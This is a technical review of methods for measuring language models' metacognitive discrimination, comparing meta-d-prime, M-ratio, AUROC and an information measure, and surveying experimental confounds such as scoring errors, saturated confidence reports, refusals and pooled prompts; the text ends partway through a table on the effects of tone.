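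Finally, they look for the d-prime whose curve best matches the model's ratings. Suppose a model has a type-1 d-prime of 2 and no bias towards either answer, which makes it right 84% of the time. It gives high confidence to 45% of its right answers and 22% of its wrong ones. An ideal observer with the same d-prime that also gave high confidence to 45% of its right answers would give it to only 6% of its wrong ones. The model's rates match the middle row of the table above, which is for an observer with a d-prime of 1, so its meta-d-prime is 1.

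The M-ratio is meta-d-prime divided by type-1 d-prime, which is 0.5 here. A value of 1 means that the confidence ratings are as informative as the evidence behind the answers allows. Fleming and Lau interpret a value of 0.7 to mean that 30% of that evidence is lost between the answer and the confidence rating. The ratio can exceed 1 if the model gains information after it answers, for example by reasoning further before it rates its confidence.

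With more than two confidence levels, no single curve passes through every point, so the fitting program chooses the meta-d-prime and thresholds that make the observed ratings most probable. It maximizes the sum of n × log(P) over all combinations of question type, answer and rating, where n is the number of times the combination occurred and P is the probability the ideal observer would give that rating.

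The fit also needs a rule for the ideal observer's bias between the two answers. Maniscalco and Lau keep the ratio of the criterion, c, to d-prime at its observed value. If the real observer has a d-prime of 3 and a c of 1, an ideal observer with a d-prime of 1 gets a c of 1/3. Keeping c at 1 would put the criterion beyond the means of both distributions and make this observer far more biased than the real one.

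The confidence thresholds for the two answers can vary independently, so a model may report high confidence more readily for one answer than for the other. In one of Maniscalco and Lau's examples, an observer with a d-prime of 2 and thresholds of −1 and 1 gives high confidence to 59% of right answers and 14% of wrong ones. With thresholds of −1.5 and 0.76, the observer still gives high confidence to 14% of wrong answers, but to only 54% of right ones. A type-2 ROC curve that pools both answers counts this as poorer discrimination, while meta-d-prime counts it as a difference in thresholds. Maniscalco and Lau regard the choice between these treatments as an open question. For a study of prompts, the meta-d-prime treatment seems better, because an instruction to be careful about "positive" verdicts could produce this pattern without changing the evidence.

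Noise in the evidence behind a confidence rating lowers the M-ratio, but so do confidence thresholds that vary from trial to trial, and the measure doesn't separate the two causes. Maniscalco and Lau simulated the first cause with ten million trials of an observer whose d-prime was 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the evidence before the confidence rating reduced the fitted meta-d-prime to 1.07. If a prompt lowers a language model's M-ratio, the model may have worse information about its errors, or it may just be using the confidence scale less consistently.

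The method also assumes that the task has two possible answers, that the evidence for them follows normal distributions with equal variances, and that confidence comes from that evidence or a degraded version of it. The questions should be about equally difficult, which is easy to arrange with flashes of light but rare in a benchmark. And d-prime must not be close to zero, because dividing by a very small number gives extreme ratios.

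### Three language models on two-choice tasks

Servajean and Servajean chose tasks that meet the first of these conditions. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted the word "the". The models gave their answer and a verbalized confidence from 1 to 5 in the same reply. Each model judged 20,000 sentences in the sentiment task and 10,000 in each of the other two. The sentiment task needed more sentences because the models made few errors on it, and an unbiased observer with a d-prime of 3.2 is wrong only about 5% of the time.

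| Task | Model | Type-1 d-prime | M-ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Sentiment | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Sentiment | Mistral | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Speech or writing | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Speech or writing | Mistral | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
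| Missing "the" | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Missing "the" | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so the confidence ratings reflected most, but never all, of the available evidence. DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.80 on sentiment to 0.57 on missing words, while its M-ratio stayed between 0.65 and 0.71, with no significant difference between tasks. DeepSeek was much worse at spotting the missing word, so there was less evidence for its confidence ratings to reflect. AUROC alone would make this look like a collapse in self-knowledge. Across the nine combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC and type-1 d-prime was 0.9.

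The two measures can even rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC than Mistral on the speech-or-writing task (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean picked this pair to illustrate the problem, but the two results differ in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio mostly agreed.

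Type-1 performance doesn't explain all the variation in AUROC. Coarse ratings also lower AUROC by creating ties. The models used the full confidence scale only on the sentiment task, and Mistral used essentially two of the five ratings on the missing-word task. GPT-5's meta-d-prime on sentiment was 2.77, and an unbiased ideal observer with that d-prime and a fine scale would have an AUROC of 0.88, close to the measured 0.87. Mistral's meta-d-prime on missing words was 0.86, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.64, well above the measured 0.55. The meta-d-prime fit compensates for the missing ratings, but only by assuming the shape of the rest of the curve.

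### What studies of people show about the M-ratio

The M-ratio should stay the same when a task gets easier or when a person becomes more willing to report high confidence. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested this for 17 measures on six large human datasets, all from two-choice tasks. Rahnev compared the effects using Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations.

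Easier questions raised AUROC by 2.29 standard deviations and lowered the M-ratio by 0.18. The M-ratio thus removes nearly all of the dependence on performance and slightly overcorrects. Subtracting d-prime from meta-d-prime avoids small denominators, but it overcorrected more, with an effect of −0.58. However, Guggenmos found in *Measuring metacognitive performance* (2021) that people's M-ratios were significantly correlated with their d-primes and that the M-ratio had low reliability.

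Rahnev then recoded people's ratings to imitate a general tendency towards higher or lower confidence. Higher confidence raised the M-ratio by 0.27 standard deviations and AUROC by 0.51. The effect on AUROC comes from ratings that the recoding merged, and a model that answers "95%" to nearly everything merges its confidence levels in the same way. On a coarse scale, both measures depend partly on the threshold.

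Bias towards one of the two answers had no significant effect on any of the 17 measures, but only ten people took part in that experiment. Such bias could still affect AUROC, which in theory depends on the type-1 criterion. Servajean and Servajean found that prompts describing one answer as risky move that criterion in language models.

These results come from people doing mostly perceptual tasks, so the exact effect sizes won't carry over to language models. Rahnev's claim that a good measure should be stable also applies only when the same task gets easier. A model may really be better at monitoring its judgments of sentiment than its search for missing words, so M-ratios that differ between tasks don't necessarily mean the measure is faulty.

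The human data also give a rough idea of the sample size needed. When Rahnev calculated the measures separately from odd and even trials, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with 50 trials and 0.86 with 100. Testing an accurate language model will take many more trials, because 100 answers might contain only five errors.

### Can the M-ratio work for open-ended questions?

Most questions people ask a language model don't have two possible answers. Servajean and Servajean note that researchers can still apply the meta-d-prime method by relabelling each answer as right or wrong. They add that this may make some of the method's assumptions untenable, and that some researchers prefer not to relabel answers this way.

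Cacioli has a more basic objection, and withdrew an earlier M-ratio analysis of open-ended trivia questions because of it. On a two-choice task, d-prime comes from the answers and meta-d-prime from the confidence ratings, so their ratio compares two different things. An open-ended question has no two-choice answer to use in calculating the type-1 d-prime. The relabelling treats correctness as the stimulus and uses confidence as both the response and the rating. Both d-prime and meta-d-prime then come from the same table of correctness by confidence, and their ratio is close to 1 however well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

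The remaining differences between models mostly reflect unequal variances. In Cacioli's data, the rank correlation between the M-ratio and the slope of the z-ROC plot was 0.95. The ratio would be uninformative even if the evidence were normally distributed. An M-ratio for open answers therefore shouldn't count as evidence about how well a model monitors itself. To get an M-ratio for factual knowledge, an evaluator could instead ask the model to judge statements as true or false, although that is a different task from recalling the answer.

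As a replacement, Cacioli uses a measure that Peter Dayan introduced in 2023:

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the entropy of correctness, the uncertainty about whether an answer is right when only the model's overall accuracy a is known. In bits, it equals −a × log₂(a) − (1 − a) × log₂(1 − a). I is the mutual information, which measures how much the confidence report reduces that uncertainty on average. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence is uninformative and 1 if it identifies every error. Using it doesn't require normal distributions or questions with only two possible answers.

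For the 1,000 answers in the earlier worked example, accuracy is 70% and H is 0.88 bits. Under the baseline prompt, an average of 0.79 bits of uncertainty remains once the confidence label is known, so the label removes 0.09 bits, or 10% of the original uncertainty. It removes 18% under prompt B, which improved discrimination, and 9% under prompt A, which only raised the threshold. So with just two labels, a pure threshold shift can change this measure too. Like resolution, this measure stays the same if the model swaps the two labels.

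Small samples make mutual information look larger than it is, because confidence and correctness always show some association by chance. Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidence scores among the answers 2,000 times, which destroys any real association, and subtracting the average mutual information of the shuffled data from the original estimate.

Cacioli applied the information measure to the token-probability confidence of four small open models, sorted into eight bins. On trivia questions, after the answer scoring was corrected, the measure ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2-9B to 0.30 for a version of Llama-3-8B without instruction training. Keeping only the more confident half of each model's answers also raised accuracy more for Llama (26 percentage points) than for Gemma (17). However, AUROC ranked the four models in the same order as the information measure did on both sets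 of questions, so the information measure added little here.

Cacioli calls the information measure a measure of efficiency, but it doesn't compare the confidence reports with the best that the evidence allowed, so it also can't serve the M-ratio's main purpose. Dividing by entropy adjusts for how many answers are right, but not for how much evidence the model had about each one. For the ideal observer, the measure rises from about 0.06 at a type-1 d-prime of 1 to 0.19 at a d-prime of 2.

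### Choosing a measure

| Comparison | Main measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Two-choice questions, where accuracy differs | M-ratio, reported with d-prime | Whether the model uses enough of the confidence scale |
| Multiple choice with more than two options | AUROC | Whether accuracy and the number of options are the same |
| Open-ended answers | AUROC, with the information measure as a supplement | Whether accuracy is similar |
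| Two prompts applied to the same answers | Change in AUROC | Whether one prompt produces more ties |

The number of answer options affects both measures because some guesses are right by luck. Suppose a model has learned the answers to half the questions and guesses the rest at random, reporting high confidence in the learned answers and low confidence in the guesses. On open-ended questions, if no guess is right, its AUROC is 1. With four options, a quarter of the low-confidence guesses are right, and AUROC falls to 0.90. With two options, it falls to 0.83. The information measure falls further, from 1 to 0.58 with four options and 0.38 with two. The model separates learned answers from guesses perfectly in all three cases, so neither measure can compare self-knowledge across tests with different formats.

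Two prompts are easier to compare if both are used to collect confidence reports on the same finished answers, as in the bug-finding study. Accuracy and type-1 d-prime are then identical under the two prompts, so neither can cause a change in AUROC, whatever the format of the questions. On two-choice tasks, the M-ratio adds nothing to meta-d-prime, because its denominator, type-1 d-prime, is the same under both prompts.

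Ties can still distort the comparison if one prompt produces a wide range of percentages and the other produces mostly "90%" and "95%". In that case, the evaluator should plot both ROC curves and compare hit rates at a false-alarm rate that both prompts actually reached. To estimate uncertainty, the evaluator should resample questions and keep each answer's two confidence reports together, so that differences in difficulty between questions don't obscure the effect of the prompt.

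## What else can move the numbers, and how can an experiment rule it out?

AUROC can differ between two prompts even if the model's confidence is equally informative about its errors under both. The prompt may change which answers the model gets wrong, lead it to use fewer distinct confidence values, or lead it to give no report on some questions. Mistakes in scoring the answers and the way researchers combine the data can also create a difference. Most of these problems have a remedy, but researchers usually have to build it into the experiment from the start.

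### Changed answers

Cacioli asked three small models 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for 168,000 trials, and measured confidence from token probabilities. Cacioli had expected temperature to work like a change in payoffs, which can make people more willing to say "yes" without improving what they see, but AUROC and c both changed with temperature. The table shows the results for trivia questions.

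| Model | AUROC at temperature 0.1 | AUROC at 1.0 | AUROC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.738 | 0.773 | 0.809 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.764 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B without instruction training | 0.751 | 0.836 | 0.857 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Accuracy fell as temperature rose, for instance from 59.2% to 33.6% on trivia for the Llama model without instruction training. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to a wider spread of confidence scores. The new errors were probably also easy to detect, because an answer made of improbable words is often wrong and has a low token probability, which is the confidence score.

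Cacioli later reanalysed these trials together with a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B, using corrected scoring and the information measure I/H. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the measure varied by only 0.009 for Mistral, 0.016 for Llama-3-Instruct and 0.027 for Gemma, but by 0.103 for the Llama model without instruction training. Over this narrower range, raising the temperature lowered accuracy for all four models but hardly changed how informative confidence was for three of them.

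The narrower range explains only part of the difference between the two analyses. In the first one, Mistral's AUROC had already risen by 0.049 between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0. At a temperature of 1.0, before any correction of the scoring, its AUROC was 0.713 in the first analysis and 0.855 in the second. Binning may have contributed to this gap. The first analysis sorted the confidence scores into 20 bins of equal width, and at low temperatures most of Mistral's scores may have fallen into a few of them. Scores in the same bin count as ties, which lower AUROC. This explanation is a conjecture, since Cacioli reports that AUROC was robust to a different binning. The z-ROC slopes also changed, from below 1 for every model in the first analysis to between 0.78 and 1.18 in the second, and correcting the scoring barely affected them. The unequal variances found in the first analysis are therefore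 less certain.

Verbalized confidence has the same problem when the answers change. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) collected answers and confidence percentages from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each. AUROC rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 3 made 321 errors with at least 70% confidence, and Gemma 4 answered 83% of those questions correctly. On the ones it still got wrong, its confidence was only 2.7 points lower than Gemma 3's. Most of the gain therefore came from correcting confident errors rather than from lowering confidence in wrong answers.

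AUROC rose less between Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, from 0.708 to 0.798. Opus 4.5 was 7.9 points less confident on the confident errors that persisted, which Cacioli interprets as better monitoring. But its confidence fell by 7.8 points on the errors it had corrected, so this comparison alone would also fit a general drop in confidence on difficult questions. The same two explanations are possible when two prompts produce different answers.

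A confidence request can stop a model from answering. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, replaced a request for a percentage with a list of ten verbal categories. In five of seven models, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 59–76% to between 0.2% and 4.2%. The prompt referred to "the answer above" before the models had given one, so they may have reported a category without answering the question.

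### Storing the answers

The remedy is to collect and score the answers once, then ask for confidence in those same answers under each prompt, as in the bug-finding study and the trivia study by Meyer and colleagues. Each request should start a new conversation so that earlier reports can't influence later ones. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* used a suitable format, which showed the model the question, the options and its earlier answer, then asked for a confidence category.

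An experiment has to present the stored answer the same way under every prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer placed in their own turn than in the same answer placed in the user's message. Showing a model its own answer again doesn't necessarily change its reports much, though. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) inserted each model's answer into the original confidence prompt and had the model write only the probability. This changed verbalized confidence by at most 0.022 across 20 combinations of model and dataset.

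Token-probability confidence needs more care because the probability of a stored answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang changed only that text, keeping each answer and its correctness label fixed. The average AUROC was 0.568 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.757 when it followed the prompt that originally produced it. AUROC was higher with the original prompt in all 20 combinations, so the text changed how the answers were ranked by confidence, not just the level of the scores.

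An answer also tends to be more probable under the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang tested this by generating a second set of answers with the confidence prompt. The two sets had almost the same token probability after the bare question, but after the confidence prompt, the answers it had produced scored 0.187 higher. A study that uses only answers from the baseline prompt could therefore favour the baseline. To check for this, a researcher can generate one set of answers under each prompt and measure confidence in both sets under both prompts.

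The wording of the confidence question should stay the same except for the instruction under test. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gave verbalized confidence a robustness score of 0.986 when the answer request was reworded and 0.913 when the confidence request was reworded. An incidental change to the confidence question could therefore hide the instruction's effect or be mistaken for it.

An experiment that uses stored answers measures only how an instruction affects a model's rating of a finished answer, but users see the instruction's combined effect on the answer and the rating. An evaluator who cares about both should also have the model generate and rate new answers under each prompt, and report that result separately.

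### Saturated reports

Verbalized confidence often takes only a few values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) found in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that Qwen3-32B used eight different values across a whole text classification test set and reported exactly 95% more than half the time. Saturation was more severe in the seven models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that Cacioli tested, where on average 91.7% of the reports were 95% or higher. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) found that verbalized confidence ranked answers well but gave users very few levels at which to set a cut-off, sometimes only one.

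Saturation lowers AUROC by creating ties, and the next table shows by how much. Every row uses the same evidence and assumes equal variances, a d-prime of 1, and wrong-answer evidence centred on 0.

| Scale | Right answers with the higher report | Wrong answers with the higher report | Right–wrong pairs that tie | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine scale | – | – | 0% | 0.76 |
| Two levels, split at 0.5 | 69% | 31% | 43% | 0.69 |
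| Two levels, split at 2.0 | 16% | 2% | 83% | 0.57 |
| Two levels, split at −1.0 | 98% | 84% | 83% | 0.57 |

The last row resembles a saturated model, which reports high confidence in nearly everything. If a cautious prompt moved its threshold from −1.0 to 0.5, the shift alone would raise AUROC from 0.57 to 0.69, which could be mistaken for a large gain in discrimination. The two-level reports would be more useful because a user could catch more errors, but the model would have no better evidence about its answers than before.

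Leaving out the tied pairs doesn't solve the problem. Among the remaining pairs, the right answer has the higher report 83% of the time with the split at 0.5 and 89% of the time with either extreme split. The extreme splits would therefore appear to be the best, even though they provide the least information.

Calculating how much of an AUROC difference comes from ties is more useful. *B-CARE* (2026) did this for two scores meant to identify a classifier's errors. One score had only seven possible values, while the other took about 790 values on 800 examples and had an AUROC 0.094 to 0.097 higher. Using the finer score only to break the coarse score's ties raised the coarse score's AUROC to about 0.77–0.79. The same calculation works for two prompts, using the baseline reports to break ties among the prompted ones and vice versa. If breaking the ties removes the gap between the prompts, the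 coarser scale may have caused it.

If token probabilities are available, a researcher can get a finer scale from the confidence report. Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted each possible digit of the percentage by the probability the model gave it, instead of using only the digits it wrote. The number of different values rose from at most 12 to at least 630, and average AUROC rose from 0.661 to 0.670. This measure mixes verbalized and token-probability confidence, so a study should report it under its own name.

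They also show that how gaps between confidence values are treated can reverse a ranking of methods. They measured the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers rejected for low confidence. When they joined the points with straight lines, agreement among sampled answers was the best of five methods, at 0.808. When they used steps, which match the cut-offs a user can choose, it was the worst, at 0.683. A comparison of two prompts should use the same rule for both and report how many different confidence values each prompt produced.

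### Validity screens

A validity screen checks for saturation before the researcher calculates any measure of discrimination. Cacioli (2026), in *Screen Before You Interpret*, adapted the idea from personality tests, which have scales for detecting people who answer "true" to everything. The screen divides reports into high and low confidence and classes a set as invalid in any of three cases:

- at least 95% of wrong answers have high confidence;
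- at least half of the right answers have low confidence;
- wrong answers have high confidence more often than right answers do.

Each verdict also requires a confidence interval that makes the pattern reasonably certain. A set is valid only if its hit rate is clearly above its false-alarm rate. Otherwise, the verdict is indeterminate.

Whether a model passes the screen depends heavily on the cut-off between high and low confidence. With a cut-off of 50%, 24 of the 33 models in the multiple-choice data failed, because the typical model reported 90% or more on 91% of the questions. With a cut-off between 90% and 95%, 28 or 29 of them passed. A study should therefore fix the cut-off in advance, ideally at the value a user would apply. It also needs at least 35 wrong answers to confirm that a model is confident in everything, even if the model gave all of them with high confidence. If it gave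 exactly 95% of them with high confidence, the study needs 139.

The screen is useful for finding prompts under which the reports are too uniform to compare, but passing it doesn't mean that discrimination is good. Gemma 3 12B passed at 95% with an AUROC of 0.505. A change from invalid to valid also doesn't show that a prompt improved discrimination, since lowering every report can move some of them below the cut-off.

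### Scoring errors

AUROC also depends on which answers the scorer marks as right. In the data behind the temperature study, an automatic scorer accepted an answer if it matched or closely resembled a listed one. It often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences. Compared with human judgments, it missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

Cacioli corrected the scoring by also accepting answers that contained a listed answer, which raised agreement with the human judgments from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, and its I/H fell from 0.328, the highest of the four models, to 0.206, the third highest. In the original analysis, ranking the models by accuracy gave exactly the reverse of ranking them by how informative their confidence was. After the correction, the rank correlation between the two was −0.80 on trivia questions and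 0 on the second question set. About 18% of the answers that the corrected scorer rejects are still right, and this share varies between models by a factor of 2.4.

The temperature study found that the scorer missed 30.1% of correct answers overall. It assumed that the misses affected all conditions equally, so comparisons would still hold. The later check showed that the assumption was wrong for comparisons between models. It may also be wrong for comparisons between prompts, because an instruction to be careful or to explain can make answers longer.

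Suppose that, in the earlier example with 700 right and 300 wrong answers, the true AUROC is 0.76 under both prompts and the scorer marks some right answers as wrong at random. If it does this to 10% of them under the baseline prompt, 70 right answers are counted with the 300 wrong ones. Their confidence is, on average, as high as that of the other right answers, so the measured AUROC falls to 0.71. If the second prompt makes answers longer and the scorer marks 30% of the right ones as wrong, the measured AUROC falls to 0.65. The second prompt then seems to have harmed discrimination, although it changed only the style of the answers.

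When a scorer marks correct answers as wrong, and these mistakes are related to the model's confidence, they can push AUROC in either direction. Correcting them lowered Mistral's AUROC from 0.855 to 0.792. The affected answers must therefore have had unusually low token-probability confidence, which made the model appear better at spotting errors than it was.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed how this can distort comparisons across a whole field. They tested eight confidence measures with seven automatic scorers. Answer length, included as a simple baseline, was competitive with real confidence measures when the scorer relied on word overlap or text similarity, but ranked last when another language model judged the answers. Model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. However, they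 warn against using the same model to judge answers and to produce the confidence scores, since its mistakes in the two roles may be related.

Multiple-choice letters and single numbers are safer because a scorer can match them exactly. However, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out that the length bias returns if the scorer fails to identify the chosen option more often in long answers and counts those failures as wrong. The format can also change between conditions. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model gave its choice as a capital letter before fine-tuning and as a lower-case letter followed by text afterwards, so each version needed its own rule for reading the answer.

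Storing the answers removes most of this problem, because both prompts then share the same correctness labels. But if a cautious prompt lowers confidence mainly in long answers, and the scorer wrongly rejects long answers, AUROC will still rise without any real gain in discrimination. Someone who hasn't seen the confidence reports should check a sample of the labels, including both long and short answers.

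### Refusals and missing reports

A cautious prompt may lead a model to refuse some questions instead of lowering its confidence. In a small test within the temperature study, a conservative instruction led Llama-3-Instruct to refuse 10.6% of questions and Mistral to refuse 8.0%. The refused questions are unlikely to be a random sample. If they are the ones for which the model has the weakest evidence, refusing them removes the errors that would have been easiest to detect.

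Suppose that d-prime is 1 and the model declines to report its confidence whenever the evidence is below the average for wrong answers. It then reports on 84% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones. AUROC falls from 0.76 for all answers to 0.69 for those with a report, even though the refusals predicted errors well. If the researcher treats each refusal as the lowest possible report, AUROC is 0.75. This calculation requires stored answers, because without them the researcher cannot mark the refused cases as right or wrong.

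Treating a refusal as a confident error can produce a striking but false result. Cacioli initially reported that DeepSeek-R1 tended to withdraw its right answers and keep its wrong ones. But the model had declined 71 of the 72 questions in one part of the test. The software recorded these refusals as kept answers, and the scorer marked them as wrong. On the remaining parts, the model withdrew 95% of its right answers and made only six errors, too few to show whether it was more likely to withdraw wrong answers than right ones.

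Software can also change a model's score by filling in missing confidence reports. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, the program entered 50% when it couldn't find a number in the reply, which happened for 980 of the 1,500 replies from GPT-oss-120B. The model's AUROC was 0.530 with these values included and 0.800 on the 518 usable replies. The 0.800 is uncertain too, because the share of missing reports ranged from 59% to 74% across subjects.

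Missing reports can also be related to correctness. In Cacioli's saturation study, the program failed to read the reply in 18.8% of trials with right answers and 10.1% of those with wrong ones. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) includes only prompt variants with a valid-report rate of at least 80%. This minimum catches severe failures, but it can't show whether the remaining reports are a fair sample. Researchers should publish the share of missing reports separately for right and wrong answers under each prompt. They should also compare the prompts on questions with reports under both, then repeat the comparison counting refusals as the lowest confidence report.

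### Pooled prompts and unstable thresholds

Combining the reports from several prompts before calculating AUROC can create discrimination that doesn't exist under any of them. Suppose a model gives 100 answers under each of two prompts. It gets 90 right under the first prompt and reports 90% confidence every time. It gets 50 right under the second and reports 60% every time. The AUROC is 0.5 under each prompt, because all the reports under that prompt are the same. It is 0.74 for the combined answers, because most of the right answers came from the prompt with the higher reports.

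Pooling reports from different prompts can also hide discrimination. If two prompts rate the same answers with a d-prime of 1, but one lowers all the evidence by one standard deviation, the AUROC is 0.76 under each prompt and 0.74 for the combined reports. Calculating AUROC separately for each prompt avoids this, and the results can be averaged if a single figure is necessary. The same caution applies to pooling subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an overall AUROC of 0.712 on the multiple-choice questions, but 0.889 on applied and professional subjects and 0.485 on natural science.

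A reporting threshold may also vary from one answer to the next. If the variation is random with standard deviation s, it has the same effect as adding noise to the evidence, and it lowers a d-prime of 1 to 1/√(1 + s²). AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.74 when s is 0.5 and to 0.69 when s is 1.

Repeating each request can reveal this kind of variation. Averaging four independent reports reduces the variance of the threshold to a quarter, so with an s of 1 the AUROC would rise from 0.69 to 0.74. But repetition can't correct a threshold that depends on the question. If a model reported lower confidence about medicine for the same evidence, the shift would appear in every repeat and look like a difference in evidence.

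A model can give different reports to the same prompt even at temperature 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends repeat tests at this setting because rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can change the output. It also warns researchers to account for caching, since a service that returns a saved reply will make the model seem perfectly consistent.

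### Comparing the prompts

When both models have reported confidence in the same answers, paired resampling of the questions estimates the uncertainty of the AUROC difference. *B-CARE* and *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* both use 10,000 resamples.

With 700 right answers, 300 wrong ones and an AUROC of 0.76, the standard error of one AUROC is about 0.015. Testing two prompts on separate questions would give a standard error of about 0.021 for the difference between their AUROCs. Testing both on the same questions would lower it to about 0.0095 if the two AUROC estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The number of wrong answers matters more than the total number of questions. With 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, the standard error of one AUROC roughly doubles, to about 0.03.

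Researchers should compare the whole ROC curves as well as the areas under them. For example, the evidence for right and wrong answers might have equal variances and a d-prime of 1 under one prompt, while under another the evidence for right answers has 1.5 times the standard deviation of the evidence for wrong ones. Both prompts can have an AUROC of 0.76, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the hit rate is 26% under the first and 40% under the second. At a false-alarm rate of 50%, the hit rates are 84% and 80%. A change of threshold alone could not turn one curve into the other.

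Even identical curves don't prove that only the threshold moved, because a prompt can reorder the right answers among themselves, and the wrong ones among themselves, without changing the curve. If only the threshold moved, one increasing map should convert every baseline report into the prompted report, apart from random variation. For example, when the model reports 90% for two answers at baseline, the prompt may lower both to 70%, but it shouldn't consistently lower one to 80% and the other to 50%. Such a split can still fit a pure threshold shift if the baseline scale is coarse, because the same report of 90% can cover different levels of evidence that the new prompt separates.

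To test this, the researcher fits the increasing curve that best predicts the prompted reports from the baseline reports. The remaining errors mean little on their own, because a model's reports also vary between runs of the same prompt. A second baseline run shows how much variation to expect. In the *Atlas*, Cacioli retested one model, GLM-5, three months later with the same prompt and settings. On the 598 questions common to both runs, 98.5% of the answers were either right both times or wrong both times, but the correlation between the confidence reports was only 0.71. AUROC rose from 0.697 to 0.759, which would have looked like a clear improvement if it had followed a new instruction.

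The prompted condition needs a repeat run too, because its reports may be more or less consistent than the baseline's. If the correlation between repeats is 0.71 for the baseline and 0.80 for the new prompt, a simple shift should give a correlation of about √(0.71 × 0.80), or 0.75, between the two prompts. A much lower correlation suggests that the prompt changed how the answers rank by confidence.

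Published correlations between confidence reports from different prompts vary widely. In *Look It Up* (2025), reports from two similar confidence requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.126 between two formats in small Qwen models, below the 0.60 they had set as the minimum for treating verbalized confidence as a stable property. The low figure makes it implausible that a single increasing function maps reports in one format to reports in the other. But a repeat run would be needed to tell how much of the disagreement came from the format and how much from inconsistent reporting.

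The repeat run is also needed to test whether the prompt revealed new information about correctness. Among answers with the same baseline report, the prompted reports have to separate right answers from wrong ones better than the repeat reports do. It isn't enough for the prompted reports to be higher for the right answers. If baseline reports contain random noise, a second baseline run will show the same pattern, because two noisy readings are more informative than one.

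A researcher who concludes that a prompt caused a pure threshold shift must also show that any change in discrimination is too small to matter. This requires an equivalence test, not just a non-significant difference. With the limit of 0.016 from Cacioli's temperature study, the test supports equivalence at the 5% level if the whole 90% confidence interval for the AUROC difference lies between −0.016 and 0.016.

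This takes a large sample. With 1,000 questions and the paired standard error of 0.0095, the interval would extend about 0.016 on either side of the estimate, so the result could pass only if the observed difference were almost exactly zero. You would need at least 3,000 questions for an 80% chance of passing when there is no real difference. With a limit of 0.03, about 1,000 would be enough, and that limit may be acceptable if an AUROC difference of that size wouldn't affect any decision.

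The results for a pair of prompts then support one of these conclusions, if the confidence reports are fine-grained enough that ties have little effect.

| AUROC difference | Level and order of the reports, compared with a repeat run | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Interval within the limits | Level changes more, order is as stable, and the ROC curves match | Pure threshold shift |
| Interval within the limits | Order is less stable | The prompt reordered answers without a material change in AUROC |
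| Interval entirely above the upper limit | Rise is larger than between repeats | Discrimination improved |
| Interval entirely below the lower limit | Fall is larger than between repeats | Discrimination worsened, or the reports became less consistent |
| Interval crosses a limit | Any | The study is too small to decide whether the change matters |

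## Do instructions about tone, role or caution change discrimination?

Praising a model, giving it a role or telling it to be careful can change the confidence it reports on the same question and scale. It is harder to establish whether such wording also changes how well the reports separate right answers from wrong ones, because most experiments let the model answer again under the new wording, and several report only average confidence. None of these experiments demonstrates a pure threshold shift, and any apparent changes in discrimination have other possible explanations.

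### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, compared verbalized confidence with token-probability confidence in 30 open models. They tested the effect of tone on three of these, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B, using eight classification tasks. Before the task, the prompt contained criticism of the model's earlier answers, praise of the model as a genius, or an irrelevant remark, such as one about a conversation with a toaster about philosophy. The model then gave its answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10 in the same reply. In another version, they told the model to make its score reflect the final-layer probabilities it uses to choose each token.

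| Addition to the prompt | Average verbalized confidence | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
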